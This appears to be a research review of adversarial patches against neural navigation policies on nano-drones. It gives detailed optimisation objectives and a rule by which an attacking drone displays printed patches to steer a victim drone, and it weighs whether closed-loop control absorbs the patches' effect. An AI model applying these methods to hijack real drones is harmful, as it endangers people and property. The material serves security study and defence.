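# Adversarial patches against camera-based navigation policies on small drones

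## How small drones fly from camera images, and what an adversarial patch is

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern computed to make a neural network give a wrong output when the pattern appears in its camera image. Much of the research on these patches concerns cars, and small drones are a later target. Some small drones depend unusually heavily on their cameras. In these drones, a neural network turns each image into either a steering and speed command or a position estimate, which a fixed rule then converts into a command. The network, together with the fixed rule if there is one, is the drone's navigation policy.

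Researchers can measure a patch's effect on a network without flying a drone. They insert the patch into a stored image, run the network, and compare the output with and without the patch. The difference is the patch's single-frame effect. Flight is a closed loop, in which each command moves the drone and so changes the next image. The patch's effect in flight can differ from its single-frame effect, for reasons that depend on what the network outputs and how that output is processed before it reaches the motors.

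Larger drones usually estimate their own motion, build a three-dimensional map of their surroundings and then plan a safe path through it. This takes more computing power than the smallest drones have. Palossi, Loquercio and colleagues (2018), in *A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones*, put a standard drone at a kilogram or more and at least 100 watts, and a nano-drone at about 10 centimetres across, a few tens of grams and about 5 watts. They cite an estimate that a small drone can use only 5% of its power for onboard computation, which leaves a nano-drone roughly a quarter of a watt. A compact convolutional neural network (the standard type of network for images) can run within that limit because it skips the map. A policy is end-to-end when one learned network turns images into commands with no separate mapping or planning stage. Without a map, however, the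 drone has no second description of its surroundings that it could use to catch a wrong output.

### DroNet and its palm-sized versions

Loquercio, Maqueda and colleagues (2018) built *DroNet*, an eight-layer network that takes a single greyscale image of 200 × 200 pixels and outputs a steering value between −1 and 1 and a collision probability, which the researchers describe as an index rather than a true probability. They trained the steering output on a public set of over 70,000 images from car driving. They trained the collision output on about 32,000 images from a camera on bicycle handlebars, and labelled each image by hand as near an obstacle or not. The network has no memory of earlier images and no information about the drone's speed.

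Two short equations turn these outputs into commands. With $p_k$ as the collision probability and $s_k$ as the steering value at image $k$, the commanded forward speed $v_k$ and heading angle $\theta_k$ are

$$v_k = (1-\alpha)\,v_{k-1} + \alpha\,(1-p_k)\,V_{\max}$$

$$\theta_k = (1-\beta)\,\theta_{k-1} + \beta\,\tfrac{\pi}{2}\,s_k$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the top speed allowed for the place. Each equation is a low-pass filter, a running average that damps quick changes and lets slow ones through. The new command is a mixture of the previous command and what the latest image calls for. Loquercio and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ by trial, trading smoothness against speed of reaction.

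With these constants, if a drone is flying at full speed and a single image produces a false collision probability of 1, the speed command falls to 30% of the maximum. It returns to 79% on the next good image and 94% on the one after. If the false output persists, the command falls to 9% after two images. A constant wrong steering value has half of its effect on the heading command after one image and 87.5% after three, which take 0.15 seconds at the original system's rate of 20 images a second. The filters therefore shorten the effect of an isolated error but do almost nothing against a sustained one. A patch's effect then depends largely on exposure time, meaning how long the patch is large enough in the image to change the output.

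The original DroNet ran on a laptop, which received video over Wi-Fi from a Parrot Bebop 2, a hobby quadrotor, and sent back velocity commands. Palossi, Conti and Benini (2019), in *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine*, moved the design onto the Crazyflie 2.0, a 27-gram quadrotor 10 centimetres across. Their version, PULP-DroNet, runs on a low-power processor, GAP8. An added circuit board of about 5 grams carries the processor and a small grey-scale camera. They replaced the network's floating-point numbers with 16-bit fixed-point ones, and added 1,122 training images from the new camera because its pictures were poorer than those in the original training sets.

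They also changed the control rule. The speed filter uses $\alpha = 0.3$ instead of 0.7, and the steering output sets a rate of turn instead of a heading angle. These constants imply that a persistent false collision signal needs seven images to cut the speed command by 90%, up from two in the original. Seven images take more than a second at the processor's slowest setting of 6 images a second, and about 0.4 seconds at 18 images a second. The filter change therefore slows the effect of a false collision signal, but the steering change makes a false steering output more harmful, because the heading error keeps growing for as long as the wrong rate of turn lasts.

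Surface appearance alone can alter the flight of a drone like PULP-DroNet, as its longest indoor flight showed without any attacker involved. The drone covered about 113 metres of corridor at an average of 0.5 metres per second. The researchers had to lay extra white tape on the floor to get it round the two sharp bends in the middle, and the flight ended where light reflecting off glossy paint kept the collision output high. This fits the earlier finding by Loquercio and colleagues that the steering output depends mostly on line-like features in the image. It is a much stronger claim that someone can compute a pattern that alters the drone's flight as they choose when the camera sees it from the distances and angles of a real flight.

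*Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues, 2021) describes a second version of PULP-DroNet. It uses 8-bit numbers, which halves the memory needed for the network's parameters, and runs at up to 1.6 times the frame rate of the first version. The drone is a Crazyflie 2.1 and the processor is still GAP8, so these results are not an upper limit on what a nano-drone can run in 2026.

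The second version completed all five runs in a 110-metre corridor at an average speed of 1.72 metres per second, four of five at 1.96, and one of five at 2.29. The training set included images of that corridor. Results were uneven in places new to the network. The drone completed all six runs along a street, even with a person in its way, but failed all six in a narrow tunnel with a fixed obstacle. Niculescu and colleagues trace such failures to the training data, in which no image has both a steering label and a collision label. The network learned to follow a lane and to detect obstacles, but not to steer around them. A patch that raises only the collision output can slow or stop the drone, but an attacker who wants to turn it must change the steering output.

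The second version's control rule is also more elaborate. The researchers noticed that for some obstacles straight ahead, the collision output swung between values above 0.8 and values below 0.3 even without an attack, so they added a running total. Each image adds the collision probability minus 0.3 to the total, which stays between 0 and 3, and the controller then adds one fifth of the updated total to that image's collision probability. Speed falls with the square of the remaining margin, and new filters then smooth the speed (with a constant of 0.6) and the rate of turn (0.7). The running total steadies the drone in front of real obstacles, but it would also prolong a false alarm. A collision output held at 1 raises the total from 0 to 3 in five images, while an output of 0 takes ten images to bring it back down, or about 0.8 seconds at the 12.8 images a second that the system reached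 in flight.

### Policies that estimate a position first

*Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues, 2017) describes TrailNet, a system developed at NVIDIA that follows forest paths. Of the four systems, only TrailNet needs a larger drone, a quadcopter with an NVIDIA Jetson TX1 computer on board. For each image, the network gives three probabilities for the drone's heading (facing left of the trail, along it or right of it) and three for its sideways offset (left of the trail's centre, on it or right of it). The researchers found that heading alone was not enough, because a drone flying parallel to the trail but near its edge gets no signal to turn and eventually hits branches.

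A fixed rule turns the six probabilities into an angle:

$$\text{turn} = \beta_1\,(y^{\text{head}}_{\text{right}} - y^{\text{head}}_{\text{left}}) + \beta_2\,(y^{\text{offset}}_{\text{right}} - y^{\text{offset}}_{\text{left}}), \qquad \beta_1 = \beta_2 = 10^\circ$$

A positive angle is a turn to the left. If the network gives 0.8 to "facing right" and 0.1 to "facing left", with 0.6 and 0.2 for the corresponding offsets, the drone turns 7° + 4° = 11° to the left. The controller then places a waypoint some distance ahead at that angle and passes it to the flight controller as a setpoint, which is a position, speed or heading to reach. One decision cannot exceed 20°, whatever the image contains. In DroNet, a full steering value stands for 90° before filtering, so a patch that pushed both networks to their extremes would produce a much larger unfiltered turn command per image in DroNet.

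The TrailNet drone also ran two other vision modules. One was a network that detected people, animals and vehicles, and made the drone stop and hover when one filled enough of the image. The other estimated depth from the camera's motion so that the drone could avoid obstacles. The nano-drones have to fly without most of this.

PULP-Frontnet has the different task of keeping the drone in front of a person at a constant distance. Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021), in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation*, trained it on grey images of 160 × 96 pixels to estimate four quantities: the person's position relative to the drone in three dimensions, and the angle at which the person is turned. A hand-written rule on the Crazyflie's main processor then uses this estimate to work out where the drone should be and update the desired velocity. PULP-Frontnet is therefore not strictly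 end-to-end, though it also works without a map.

Four loops run at once on the drone. The camera loop grabs images, and the inference loop runs the network on the newest one. When a new estimate arrives, the high-level control loop converts it from the drone's frame of reference to one fixed in the room and combines it with earlier estimates in a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements. The low-level loop keeps the drone stable and drives it towards the setpoint, correcting position 100 times a second and attitude 500 times a second. The Kalman filter is based on the assumptions that the person moves smoothly and that the network's errors average out to zero. Ordinary errors may come close to averaging out, but those caused by a patch that always shifts the estimate in the same direction do not, and they affect the filter much as a real movement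 by the person would.

The drone completed all 18 flights with people who were not in the training data. Its median position error was 41 centimetres, versus 26 with an ideal external tracking system, so the control layers tolerate a fair amount of everyday inaccuracy.

The table below compares the palm-sized systems. The frame rates for the standard PULP-Frontnet come from two later papers on the same network, *Adaptive Deep Learning for Efficient Visual Pose Estimation aboard Ultra-low-power Nano-drones* (2024) and *Training on the Fly* (2024), and differ slightly between them. The power figure for PULP-DroNet's fastest setting is the 2019 one; the 2018 paper gives 284 milliwatts.

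| System | Camera image | Network output | Images per second | Power for vision processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULP-DroNet | grey, from a 320 × 240 camera | steering value, collision probability | 6 to 18 | 64 to 272 mW |
| PULP-DroNet, second version | same type of camera | same | about 9 to 19 on the bench, up to 12.8 in flight | about 35 to 119 mW |
| PULP-Frontnet, standard | grey, 160 × 96 | position and angle of a person | 45 to 48 | 92 to 96 mW |
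| PULP-Frontnet, fastest variant | grey, smaller than 160 × 96 | same | up to 135 | 86 mW |

These are small, coarse greyscale images. The coarseness also limits the attacker, because fine detail in a distant patch never reaches the network. A drone that flies at 1.5 metres per second and processes 6 images a second travels 25 centimetres between decisions, so a patch ahead of it appears slightly larger in each image.

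### What a patch is and how an attacker computes one

In these attacks, the attacker is the person or drone that presents the patch, and the victim is the drone whose network the patch is meant to fool. The attacker changes only what is in front of the victim's camera, not the victim's software.

In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern $P^{*}$ that solves

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{C,\,T,\,\eta}\Big[\,\big\lVert f_\theta\big(\text{place}(C,P,T)+\eta\big) - \bar{y}\,\big\rVert\,\Big]$$

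Here $C$ is a background image, $T$ is a transformation that sets the patch's size, angle and position in that image, and "place" is the operation that pastes the patch in. Disturbances such as noise and changes in lighting are represented by $\eta$. The network $f_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, computes an output from the resulting image, and $\bar{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The double bars denote the distance between these two outputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many backgrounds, placements and disturbances. The attacker chooses the patch's pixels so that the network's output is, on average, as close as possible to $\bar{y}$ across the images the camera might plausibly record.

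The search for $P^{*}$ works like training a network, except that the algorithm adjusts the pixels of the patch instead of the network's parameters, which stay fixed. It changes each pixel in the direction that reduces the distance. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, used an objective of this kind against PULP-Frontnet, with a position they chose for the person as the target. They used 4,028 images published with the network as backgrounds, and added 2,116 from flights in their own laboratory so that the patches would still work in different surroundings.

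Averaging over transformations makes the patch rely on features that survive small changes in appearance. A pattern optimised for a single image, at one exact spot, might work only in that alignment, which never holds in flight. A quadrotor tilts to accelerate, by about 15° up or down according to Palossi and colleagues' PULP-Frontnet work, and this moves the whole scene a long way within the image. The patch's size in the image changes with distance, and the printer, camera and lighting all alter its shades of grey. Hanfeld and colleagues build on a method by Thys and colleagues, who computed patches that hid people from an object detector. During the computation, Thys and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted the patches at random, and added random noise to simulate the effects of the printer, camera and lighting.

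A pattern that must work fairly well everywhere is seldom the best one for any single placement. An attacker who can control where the patch appears has less need for a pattern that works everywhere, so Hanfeld and colleagues, whose patches hang from a second drone, optimise the placement and the pattern together.

The objective also treats the images as separate draws, and adding more random variation does not fix this. In flight, the images form a sequence, and the drone's response to one image determines what the next one looks like. Suppose that a patch produces the chosen output in 80% of random placements. If the failures are scattered evenly, the filters smooth them over. But the failures may just as well all occur at the distance or angle to which the first successful turn brings the drone. The drone would fly differently in these two cases, even though the patch's average success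 rate is the same.

A patch is a different kind of attack from the better-known faint perturbation, a small change to every pixel of an image that people cannot notice but that alters a network's output. To apply a faint perturbation, the attacker must change the digital image between the camera and the network, which requires access to the video stream. This was conceivable with the first DroNet, because the images crossed a room by Wi-Fi. On the nano-drones, the camera feeds the processor directly over a few centimetres of circuit board, and in the PULP-Frontnet flights the Wi-Fi radio was off except for demonstrations and data collection. Moving the computation on board removes that route, but anyone who can put up a poster can still change what the camera sees. Results on faint perturbations, including those that Hanfeld and colleagues cite from Tian and colleagues against DroNet, show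 that a network's steering and collision outputs are sensitive to small changes, but not that a printed object in the room can exploit that sensitivity.

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network produce one chosen output, the $\bar{y}$ of the objective. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the distance from the correct output but does not control the direction of the error. Hanfeld and colleagues point out that an untargeted attack may accidentally improve the network's performance. An untargeted attack could be enough to make a drone crash or halt, but steering it to a chosen place requires targeted effects, probably several different ones in succession.

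Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's internal parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and must work from the network's responses or try a patch made for a similar network, which may not transfer. White-box access is a realistic assumption for much of the research, since the trained parameters of DroNet and PULP-DroNet are public and PULP-Frontnet is also publicly available. An attacker is less likely to have such access to a commercial product. Even when a network is public, the version on the drone may differ from the one the attacker studied, for instance by running on 8-bit numbers.

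In TrailNet's own tests, which involved no attack, accuracy on single images was a poor guide to performance in flight. Smolyanskiy and colleagues compared five networks on a fixed set of trail photographs and then on a 250-metre trail, where they measured the share of time the drone flew without human intervention. The network with the highest accuracy on the photographs, 92%, flew without intervention for 88% of the time. TrailNet scored 84% on the photographs and needed no intervention. One cause of the mismatch was overconfidence. An early version gave 90 to 99% probability to its leading answer, leaned too heavily towards flying straight, and turned too late. There is no obvious reason to expect image accuracy to be a better guide under attack.

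In another test, the researchers forced the drone to rotate for two seconds at three points along a straight trail. With TrailNet in control, it soon returned to its line each time, because every image after the forced rotation showed the trail accurately and the network's output steered the drone back to it. A patch that stays in view also corrupts this correction, but any movement it causes shifts the patch within the image and may carry it out of view. According to the takeover claim, an attacker can use patches to make the drone follow a path the attacker chose. According to the attenuation claim, filters, feedback and other control layers absorb most of a patch's single-frame effect. Nobody seriously doubts the effect on single images. The question is whether an attacker can use it to choose the flight path once the drone is moving and each wrong command changes what the camera records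 next.

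## The case that a printed patch can take control of a drone

The fullest case for the takeover claim comes from a German research group that set out to steer one small drone with patches carried by another. In *Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies*, a poster for an October 2022 conference in Wrocław, Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues predicted that an attacker who chose which patch to present would achieve "full control" of the victim. They listed real-world experiments as future work. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues computed a single patch for several chosen outputs, again without flight tests. For the kidnapping paper, released in August 2023, Hanfeld and colleagues computed several patches together, wrote a rule for the attacking drone and tested it in flights with two drones. They presented the paper at a robotics symposium in Boston that December.

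Both 2023 papers repeat the phrase "full control", and both give it a measurable meaning. The attacker has a path in mind for the victim and tries to minimise

$$\int \big\lVert \bar{p}^{\,v}(t) - p^{v}(t) \big\rVert \, dt$$

where $\bar{p}^{\,v}(t)$ is the position the attacker wants the victim to have at time $t$ and $p^{v}(t)$ is its actual position. The integral adds up path deviation, with the attacker's chosen path as the reference. Full control would keep it close to zero.

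The argument that a printed patch can take control of a drone rests on four premises. First, the network's output sets the victim's setpoint. Second, nothing else on the victim checks that output. Third, one pattern can produce a chosen output across many backgrounds, so the attacker need not know what else will be in the image. Fourth, the pattern hangs from another drone, so the attacker can hold it where it works best in the victim's image. If all four hold, the attacker can produce a series of false setpoints and so determine the victim's path. Carrying the patch on a drone can also keep it in view for as long as the attacker can keep up with the victim, which would soon fly past a poster on a wall.

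### From a false position to a sideways move

The victim in this work uses PULP-Frontnet, the person-following network. Palossi and colleagues turn its estimate into a velocity command in two steps:

$$\vec{p}_{\text{goal}} = \vec{p}_{\text{person}} + \Delta\,\vec{e}_{\text{person}}, \qquad \vec{v} = \frac{\vec{p}_{\text{goal}} - \vec{p}_{\text{drone}}}{\tau} + \vec{v}_{\text{person}}$$

Here $\vec{e}_{\text{person}}$ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the person faces, and $\Delta$ is the following distance, 1.3 metres in their flights. The goal is a point 1.3 metres in front of the person's face. $\tau$ is the time allowed to reach it, and $\vec{v}_{\text{person}}$ is the person's estimated velocity. A separate rule turns the drone to face the person. The controller limits the drone's speed to 1 metre per second and its turning rate to 0.8 radians (about 46°) per second.

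Suppose that a drone is hovering 1.3 metres from a person who is standing still, straight ahead and facing it. In coordinates that give metres ahead of the drone and metres to its left, ignoring height, the person is at (1.3, 0) and the goal is at (0, 0), so the drone stays where it is. Now a patch changes the person's estimated position to (1, 1) but leaves their estimated facing direction the same. The goal moves to (1 − 1.3, 1), or (−0.3, 1). If $\tau$ is one second, the controller commands the drone to move at 1 metre per second to the left and 0.3 metres per second backwards, and to turn 45° to the left, even though the person has not moved.

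The attack is more powerful than a single false reading because the estimated position is relative to the drone. If the patch keeps producing "1 metre ahead and 1 metre left", the false person moves with the drone, which never reaches its target. The drone also turns, which changes the direction of "left", so its path curves unless the attacker changes the output.

The example depends on PULP-Frontnet's estimate of the angle at which the person is turned. The attack does not target this output, since the target positions in both 2023 papers have three coordinates and no angle. If the false position stays at (1, 1) but the false person faces the drone, the goal is at about (0.08, 0.08), so the drone turns 45° but moves only 11 centimetres. The same false position can cause a sideways move of a metre or almost none. The angle is also the output that the network estimates least reliably, with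 an average error of roughly 28° on ordinary images. The angle may matter less for the drone that Hanfeld and colleagues flew. The original control software was not public, so they wrote their own, and they describe a setpoint that keeps the person in the centre of the camera's view. Under the published rule, though, an attacker who wants a predictable sideways move has to control the angle too, or at least know how the patch affects it.

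The Kalman filter smooths the drone's reaction to the output, and the limits on speed, turning and tilt cap it, but none of them compares the estimate with independent evidence of where the person is. The drone also carries an accelerometer, a gyroscope, an optical-flow sensor that measures its movement, and a rangefinder that measures its height. All of these sensors measure the drone's own motion, so they would help it reach a false goal accurately.

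### One loss for several targets

An attacker needs several different outputs to steer the victim, but a small drone can carry only a few patches. Hanfeld and colleagues assume at most four, one on each side of a box, both to limit weight and so that the victim's camera never sees more than one at a time. The attacking drone switches patches by turning on the spot. If there are more target positions than patches, some patches must serve several targets. This is possible because the output depends on where the patch appears in the image as well as on its pattern.

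The method therefore looks for both the patterns and their placements. A placement consists of a scale and a shift in the image. Scale corresponds roughly to the attacking drone's distance from the camera, and shift to its position left or right and up or down. Hanfeld and colleagues leave out rotation because an ordinary quadrotor cannot hover at a tilt. The operation that pastes the patch into the image is differentiable, so an algorithm can calculate how a slight change in scale or shift would alter the network's output, then improve the placement the same way it improves the pixels.

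Suppose there are $M$ patches and $K$ target positions. For patch $m$ and target $k$, the loss on a background image $C$ is the distance between the network's output and the target:

$$L_{m,k} = \big\lVert f_\theta\big(\text{place}(C, P_m, T_{m,k})\big) - \bar{p}_k \big\rVert$$

Here $P_m$ is the patch, $T_{m,k}$ is its placement for that target and $\bar{p}_k$ is the false position that the attacker wants. In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, with one patch, Hanfeld and colleagues simply sum this loss over the targets and average it over the images. With several patches, the algorithm must also work out which patch should serve which target. The kidnapping paper leaves this assignment soft during the computation. Every patch counts towards every target, with a weight that falls as its loss rises:

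$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C \in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{m,k}\,L_{m,k}, \qquad w_{m,k} = \frac{e^{-L_{m,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-L_{j,k}}}$$

where $S$ is the set of images used for the computation. The weights for each target add up to 1.

The patches come to specialise in different targets during optimisation. Suppose two patches have losses of 0.2 and 1.2 for the same target. Their weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted loss is 0.47. A slight improvement in the better patch reduces this total about thirteen times as much as an equal improvement in the worse one. Optimising for this target therefore mostly improves the better patch, so the other can be adapted to a different target. The worse patch still has a small effect on the total, so the assignment of patches to targets can still change after a poor start. After optimisation, the attacker uses the patch with the lowest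 loss for each target.

Hanfeld and colleagues state that they use this loss in place of the integral that defines control. They write the attacking drone's behaviour by hand as a separate rule, which lets them reduce the problem to finding patches and placements that give the right outputs on single images.

### Three ways to search

Hanfeld and colleagues compare three ways of minimising the loss. In joint optimisation, every step adjusts the pixels and the placements together. This is quick, but the network's response changes irregularly as a patch moves across the image, so a placement may get stuck where every small shift increases the loss, even though a much better position exists elsewhere.

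Split optimisation alternates between improving the pixels and improving the placements. The algorithm first improves the pixels with the placements fixed. It then fixes the pixels and, for each pair of patch and target, tries the current placement and nineteen random ones, improves each a little and keeps the best. The random placements mean the search can jump to a distant part of the image, which it seldom does through small adjustments alone. In the kidnapping paper, a further step then assigns a patch to each target at random, with better patches more likely to be chosen.

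Hybrid optimisation first runs the joint method, which optimises the patches' patterns and placements together. It then freezes the patches and searches more widely for better placements, using the same random restarts.

The patches must also work when the attacking drone does not hold an exact position, so Hanfeld and colleagues add random errors to every placement while computing the patches. These errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is large given that the scale may range only from 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers also add noise to the finished image and random perspective distortions that imitate a sheet of paper bending in the air.

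### Which patch to show and where to fly

The computation produces a list of patch-target pairs and a placement for each pair. The attacker's rule uses this list to steer the victim drone, based on the drone's current position and heading and the attacker's chosen destination for it.

For each pair on the list, the rule calculates the setpoint that the victim's controller would produce if the network's output were exactly the target. It selects the pair whose setpoint is closest to where the attacker wants the victim to go. It then uses that pair's placement in the image and the known properties of the victim's camera to calculate where the attacking drone must be relative to the victim and which way it must turn to show the right patch. It converts this relative position into a position in the room, and the attacking drone flies there. The calculation repeats as the victim moves.

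In the earlier example, one target is a metre ahead and a metre to the left, and another is a metre ahead and a metre to the right. Under the published control rule, and with the facing direction unchanged, these targets give setpoints of (−0.3, 1) and (−0.3, −1). If the attacker wants the victim to move half a metre to its left, the left-hand setpoint is closer, so the attacking drone shows the patch for that target. The command overshoots because no available target corresponds to half a metre. Once the victim has gone too far, the right-hand setpoint becomes the better choice. With so few targets, the attacker can keep the victim near a path only by correcting it back and forth. More targets would give finer control.

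In the terms used here, this is a reactive patch, because the attacker moves and switches it in response to the victim's motion. This strengthens the takeover claim considerably, because the patch need not produce exactly the right movement. Each new calculation starts from the victim's actual position, so small errors need not accumulate.

To apply the rule, the attacker must also know the victim's position and heading at every moment, its camera's calibration and its control rule, on top of the white-box knowledge of the network that the patches require. The rule assumes that each patch works perfectly and does not check whether the last one did. It also ignores how long the attacking drone needs to get into place. Hanfeld and colleagues list the drone's current position among the inputs, but no step of the published rule uses it. The rule may therefore choose a pair that would be ideal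 in a second's time over one that is nearly as good and available at once, and while the attacking drone moves or turns, the victim's camera may have no working patch in view.

Later studies took up parts of this scheme. The *FlyTrap* (2025) experiments used patterned umbrellas to draw commercial tracking drones closer in real flights. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacking car chooses patches based on the victim car's motion. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) let a human operator switch between patches inserted into the camera stream, but they tested this on a drone only in simulation. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD's page on Pia Hanfeld lists a follow-up paper, *Controlling Autonomous Vehicles using Continuous Adversarial Patches*, dated 15 November 2026.

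### How well the patches work on stored images

For the kidnapping paper, Hanfeld and colleagues computed the patches on 90% of 6,144 images and tested them on the other 10%, about 614 images. They compared the methods on two targets, 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to either side, and repeated each computation ten times from different random starts. The earlier paper has the same design with fewer images and larger patches.

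| | *Flying Adversarial Patches*, May 2023 | Kidnapping paper, August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | one | several |
| Images | 4,028 | 6,144 |
| Allowed patch scale | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Average test loss, hybrid against joint | 42% lower | 14% lower |
| Average test loss, hybrid against split | 4% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Computing time, hybrid against joint | about 30 times as long | about 10 times as long |

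Hybrid optimisation has the lowest loss in both papers, but its lead over the joint method shrank from 42% to 14%. Hanfeld and colleagues changed the number of patches, the images, the patch size and the simulated distortions between the papers, so no single change explains the difference. Hybrid optimisation's 0.5% lead over split optimisation is too small to matter for steering a drone. In the kidnapping paper, Hanfeld and colleagues prefer the joint method because it is much faster. This supports the takeover claim because an attacker does not need an elaborate search to find patches that work.

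The 14% may also make the hybrid method look slightly better than it is. The split and hybrid procedures assign patches to targets using losses measured on the test images, so those images were not entirely new in the final comparison. The effect is probably small, because the test images influenced only the assignment, not the patches' pixels.

A percentage also doesn't show how far the output is from the target, but *Flying Adversarial Patches* gives average losses in a comparison of starting images. The loss was 0.024 when the computation started from one particular face, 0.053 from random noise and 0.099 from a white square. If these are distances in metres, as the formula implies, the patch brings the output to within 2 to 10 centimetres of the attacker's target on average. Palossi and colleagues report that the network's estimate of a real person's position has an average error of about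 20 centimetres along each horizontal axis. On stored images, then, an attacker can set the network's output more precisely than the network can locate a person. This is perhaps the most striking evidence for the takeover claim. It also makes a 14% difference between methods look unimportant, because 14% of losses this small is only about a centimetre.

Hanfeld and colleagues concluded that starting from a face makes the attack stronger. The evidence is mixed, since the other two faces they tried ended at 0.040 and 0.052, little or no better than random noise, and results varied a good deal between trials. More usefully, they found that the unaltered face already shifted the network's output in its best placement. PULP-Frontnet is built to locate people, so part of the effect could in principle come from showing it a picture of one. However, the finished patches no longer looked human and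 performed better than the images they started from. In the kidnapping paper, the patches started as random noise, and the researchers tested that noise in the same placements as the finished patches, which separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of position alone.

Placement also matters. All three methods beat a baseline that optimized only the pixels and left each patch at a randomly chosen spot. Hanfeld and colleagues present this baseline as the method of Thys and colleagues, the earlier state of the art. It is a rather weak version of that method, because it kept the same random spot throughout the computation, whereas Thys and colleagues kept varying it. The comparison therefore shows that a bad placement can make a patch less effective, but it is weaker evidence that choosing the placement beats designing a pattern to work anywhere.

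### More patches, and targets that are hard to reach

In a second experiment in the kidnapping paper, Hanfeld and colleagues increased the number of targets from one to ten and ran five trials. Nine targets lay 1 metre ahead of the victim in a grid three wide and three high, and the tenth lay 2 metres straight ahead. Three patches gave a significantly lower loss per target than one, but going from three to five helped much less. Because one attacking drone can carry up to four patches, the researchers conclude that a single attacker is enough in most cases. The experiment involved no flying, so this conclusion applies only to the network's outputs.

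The attack worked best with up to four targets. With more, the results were more uneven because some positions are harder to produce than others. Targets more than half a metre above or below the camera gave higher losses, which Hanfeld and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such positions in PULP-Frontnet's training data. This is plausible because Palossi and colleagues collected that data with the drone on a wheeled cart, between 1.20 and 1.45 metres above the floor, so the height of people relative to the camera varied little. An attacker can choose among the outputs the network has learned to produce but has less success outside that range, so the drone should be easier to push sideways than up or down.

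Targets to the victim's right were also harder. Hanfeld and colleagues note that the people in their images stand mostly on the left. This may matter because the real person remains visible in the background image and pulls the estimate left when the patch calls for an output on the right. That explanation is likelier than rarity in the network's training data alone, because Palossi and colleagues mirrored half of their training images at random so that left and right would be equally common. If it is correct, the strength of the attack depends on where the person is, which changes all the time in flight.

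The results therefore support the premise that one pattern works across many backgrounds, but only within a narrow range. The published images all come from one 10 by 10 metre room, where Palossi and colleagues changed the lighting and moved the furniture between sessions, and the added images come from Hanfeld and colleagues' own laboratory. Consecutive images in the published set are only a fraction of a second apart. Hanfeld and colleagues describe the 90/10 split as a share of images and do not mention keeping sessions or rooms separate. If they split the images at random, many test images were nearly identical to images used to compute the patches. In that case, a low test loss shows that the patches work on new frames from familiar rooms, which is an easier test than a street or a warehouse.

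The offline tests only partly support the premise about placement. They show that some places in the image work better than others and that an algorithm can find them, but not that a drone carrying the sheet of paper can reach such a place in time and stay there while the victim moves. The tests do not cover the other two premises, because the setpoint rule and the lack of any independent check are features of the victim's design, and the offline loss is measured at the network's output, before the filter and speed limits apply. Only flight can show how much of a false position turns into movement. A patch with a loss of a few centimetres on 614 separate images could still leave the victim half a metre from the attacker's path if the attacking drone arrives late at each new position.

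## The case that closed-loop control absorbs most of a patch's effect

The claim that closed-loop control absorbs most of a patch's effect combines five arguments about what happens between a wrong network output and a wrong path. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cars.

The simplest argument is that a patch on a wall or floor stays in the camera's view only briefly. The images before and after are normal, so the attacker can affect only a short run of images.

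The view also keeps changing during that run. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) explain that a stationary patch loses effect against object detectors when the camera moves, because the viewing angle and the size of the target objects in each image change. Hanfeld and colleagues computed the patches in their kidnapping paper for a twofold range of sizes. An approach from 2 metres to 1 metre doubles the patch's apparent size and so covers that whole range. The computation did little to keep the output near its target value outside the range.

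Brief errors also have less effect on a drone's motion, because filters damp them and the drone's mass prevents it from changing speed or direction instantly.

Once the patch has left the view, a working policy steers back, as TrailNet did after its forced rotations. Suppose a patch pushes a drone sideways at speed $D$ for $T$ seconds, and the policy then removes the deviation from the original line at a rate $k$. From that moment on, the deviation is

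$$e(t) = D\,T\,e^{-k(t-T)}, \qquad t \ge T$$

If a patch pushes the drone sideways at 0.3 metres per second for one second and $k$ is 1 per second, the drone is 30 centimetres off its line when the patch disappears and 4 centimetres off two seconds later. The attack has almost no lasting effect unless the drone hits something before it recovers.

The remaining argument is that other parts of the system can override the network. For example, a rule may compare the network's output with a planned route, or a separate obstacle sensor may stop the drone.

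An attacker has to overcome all of this on the same pass. A patch that works well at 2 metres may fail at 1.5, before the filters have let much of the error through. But much of the claim depends on the drone seeing the patch only briefly. Filters absorb only short errors, and a policy can steer back only after the patch has left the camera's view. If the attacker can keep a patch in view, as Hanfeld and colleagues propose to do with a second drone, both protections weaken.

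### Tests on whole driving agents

Testing this claim requires a complete vehicle. *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, a work-in-progress paper on driver assistance and autonomous driving, pointed out that an attack affects safety only through planning, navigation and control, and that the field lacked systematic methods for tracing this effect. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues similarly complain in *AD2* (2026) that most earlier work deals with single tasks or modules.

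In an early exception from 2020, Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested patches on DriveNet, an end-to-end vehicle control network, in the driving simulator CARLA. According to the survey by Sharma and colleagues, the patches' effect depended on the environment and on whether the test ran in open loop, where the network's output does not move the car, or in closed loop. The network relied most on road edges and lane markings, which resemble the line-like features that DroNet uses. The survey does not report whether the patches had more or less effect in closed loop, or how large the difference was. The study is therefore early evidence that results on stored images do not carry over directly to driving, but not that driving weakens a patch.

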